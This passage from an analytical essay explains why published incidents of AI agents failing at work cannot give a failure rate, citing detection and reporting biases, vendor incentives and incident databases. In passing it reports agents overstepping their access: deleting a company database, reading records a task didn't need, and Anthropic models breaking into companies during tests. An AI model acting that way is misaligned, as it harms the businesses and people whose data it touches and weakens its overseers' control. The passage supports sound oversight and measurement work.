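A rate needs the number of tasks as well as the number of failures, and nobody publishes a count of all the tasks that agents complete safely at work. Published cases also leave out failures that nobody noticed or that a company kept to itself. If agents carry out $N$ tasks, a share $p$ goes wrong, companies notice a share $d$ of those failures and publish a share $r$ of the ones they notice, the expected number of published cases is

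$$C = N \times p \times d \times r.$$

Published cases alone can't show how often agents fail, because companies notice only some failures and publish only some of those. Suppose there are ten published cases from a billion tasks. If companies notice half of all failures and publish a tenth of those, there were 200 failures, or one in five million tasks. If they notice a tenth of failures and publish a hundredth of those, there were 10,000, or one in 100,000 tasks. A rise in published cases could also come from more agents, worse agents, better detection or more interest from journalists.

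Deletions and thefts are much easier to notice than unauthorized reading. When PocketOS lost its database, its customers couldn't work, and when Binance's wallets were emptied, anyone could see the transfers on a public ledger. When an agent reads a salary it shouldn't, nothing changes, so the owner may never find out. Deletions and thefts are therefore probably overrepresented in the record, since unauthorized reading is the usual form of excess access in controlled tests. Even a break-in can go unnoticed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this happened at the companies Anthropic's models entered during tests.

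Employees may also have reasons not to report incidents. Segal points out that an employee fooled by a fake recruiter has to admit to job hunting on a work computer to report it. He says he doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. Similarly, an employee who gave an agent her password against company rules would have to admit that to report a resulting incident.

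Publicity can make failures seem more common than they are. Crane's public post about his company's loss had more than 6.8 million views within a week. Many of the other cases and figures come from companies that sell security products: Aim Security, Cathedral, AppViewX, Arrakis, Astrix and SailPoint. These vendors have little reason to publish a scan that found nothing wrong, but that doesn't make their findings false. Microsoft and Anthropic confirmed the central facts of EchoLeak and Cathedral's entry.

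Incident databases inherit these biases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news stories about AI. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) labels its explanation "AI generated" and attributes the event to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Anthropic has since partly blamed its models' reasoning and recklessness. Such a monitor helps find cases, but it can't include a breach that no journalist covered, and its classifications can be no better than the coverage. If it had relied on the retelling of the PocketOS case that mentions an AWS key, it would have recorded the wrong credential and the wrong service.

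Companies that run agents are better placed to calculate a rate, because their logs can contain both the successful tasks and the failures. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed its employees' coding tasks. An employer could take a random sample of its agents' sessions each month, compare the records each agent opened with those its task required, and publish both numbers. Reviewers would find some cases where an agent read records it didn't need without triggering an alarm, but they would miss anything the logs didn't record.
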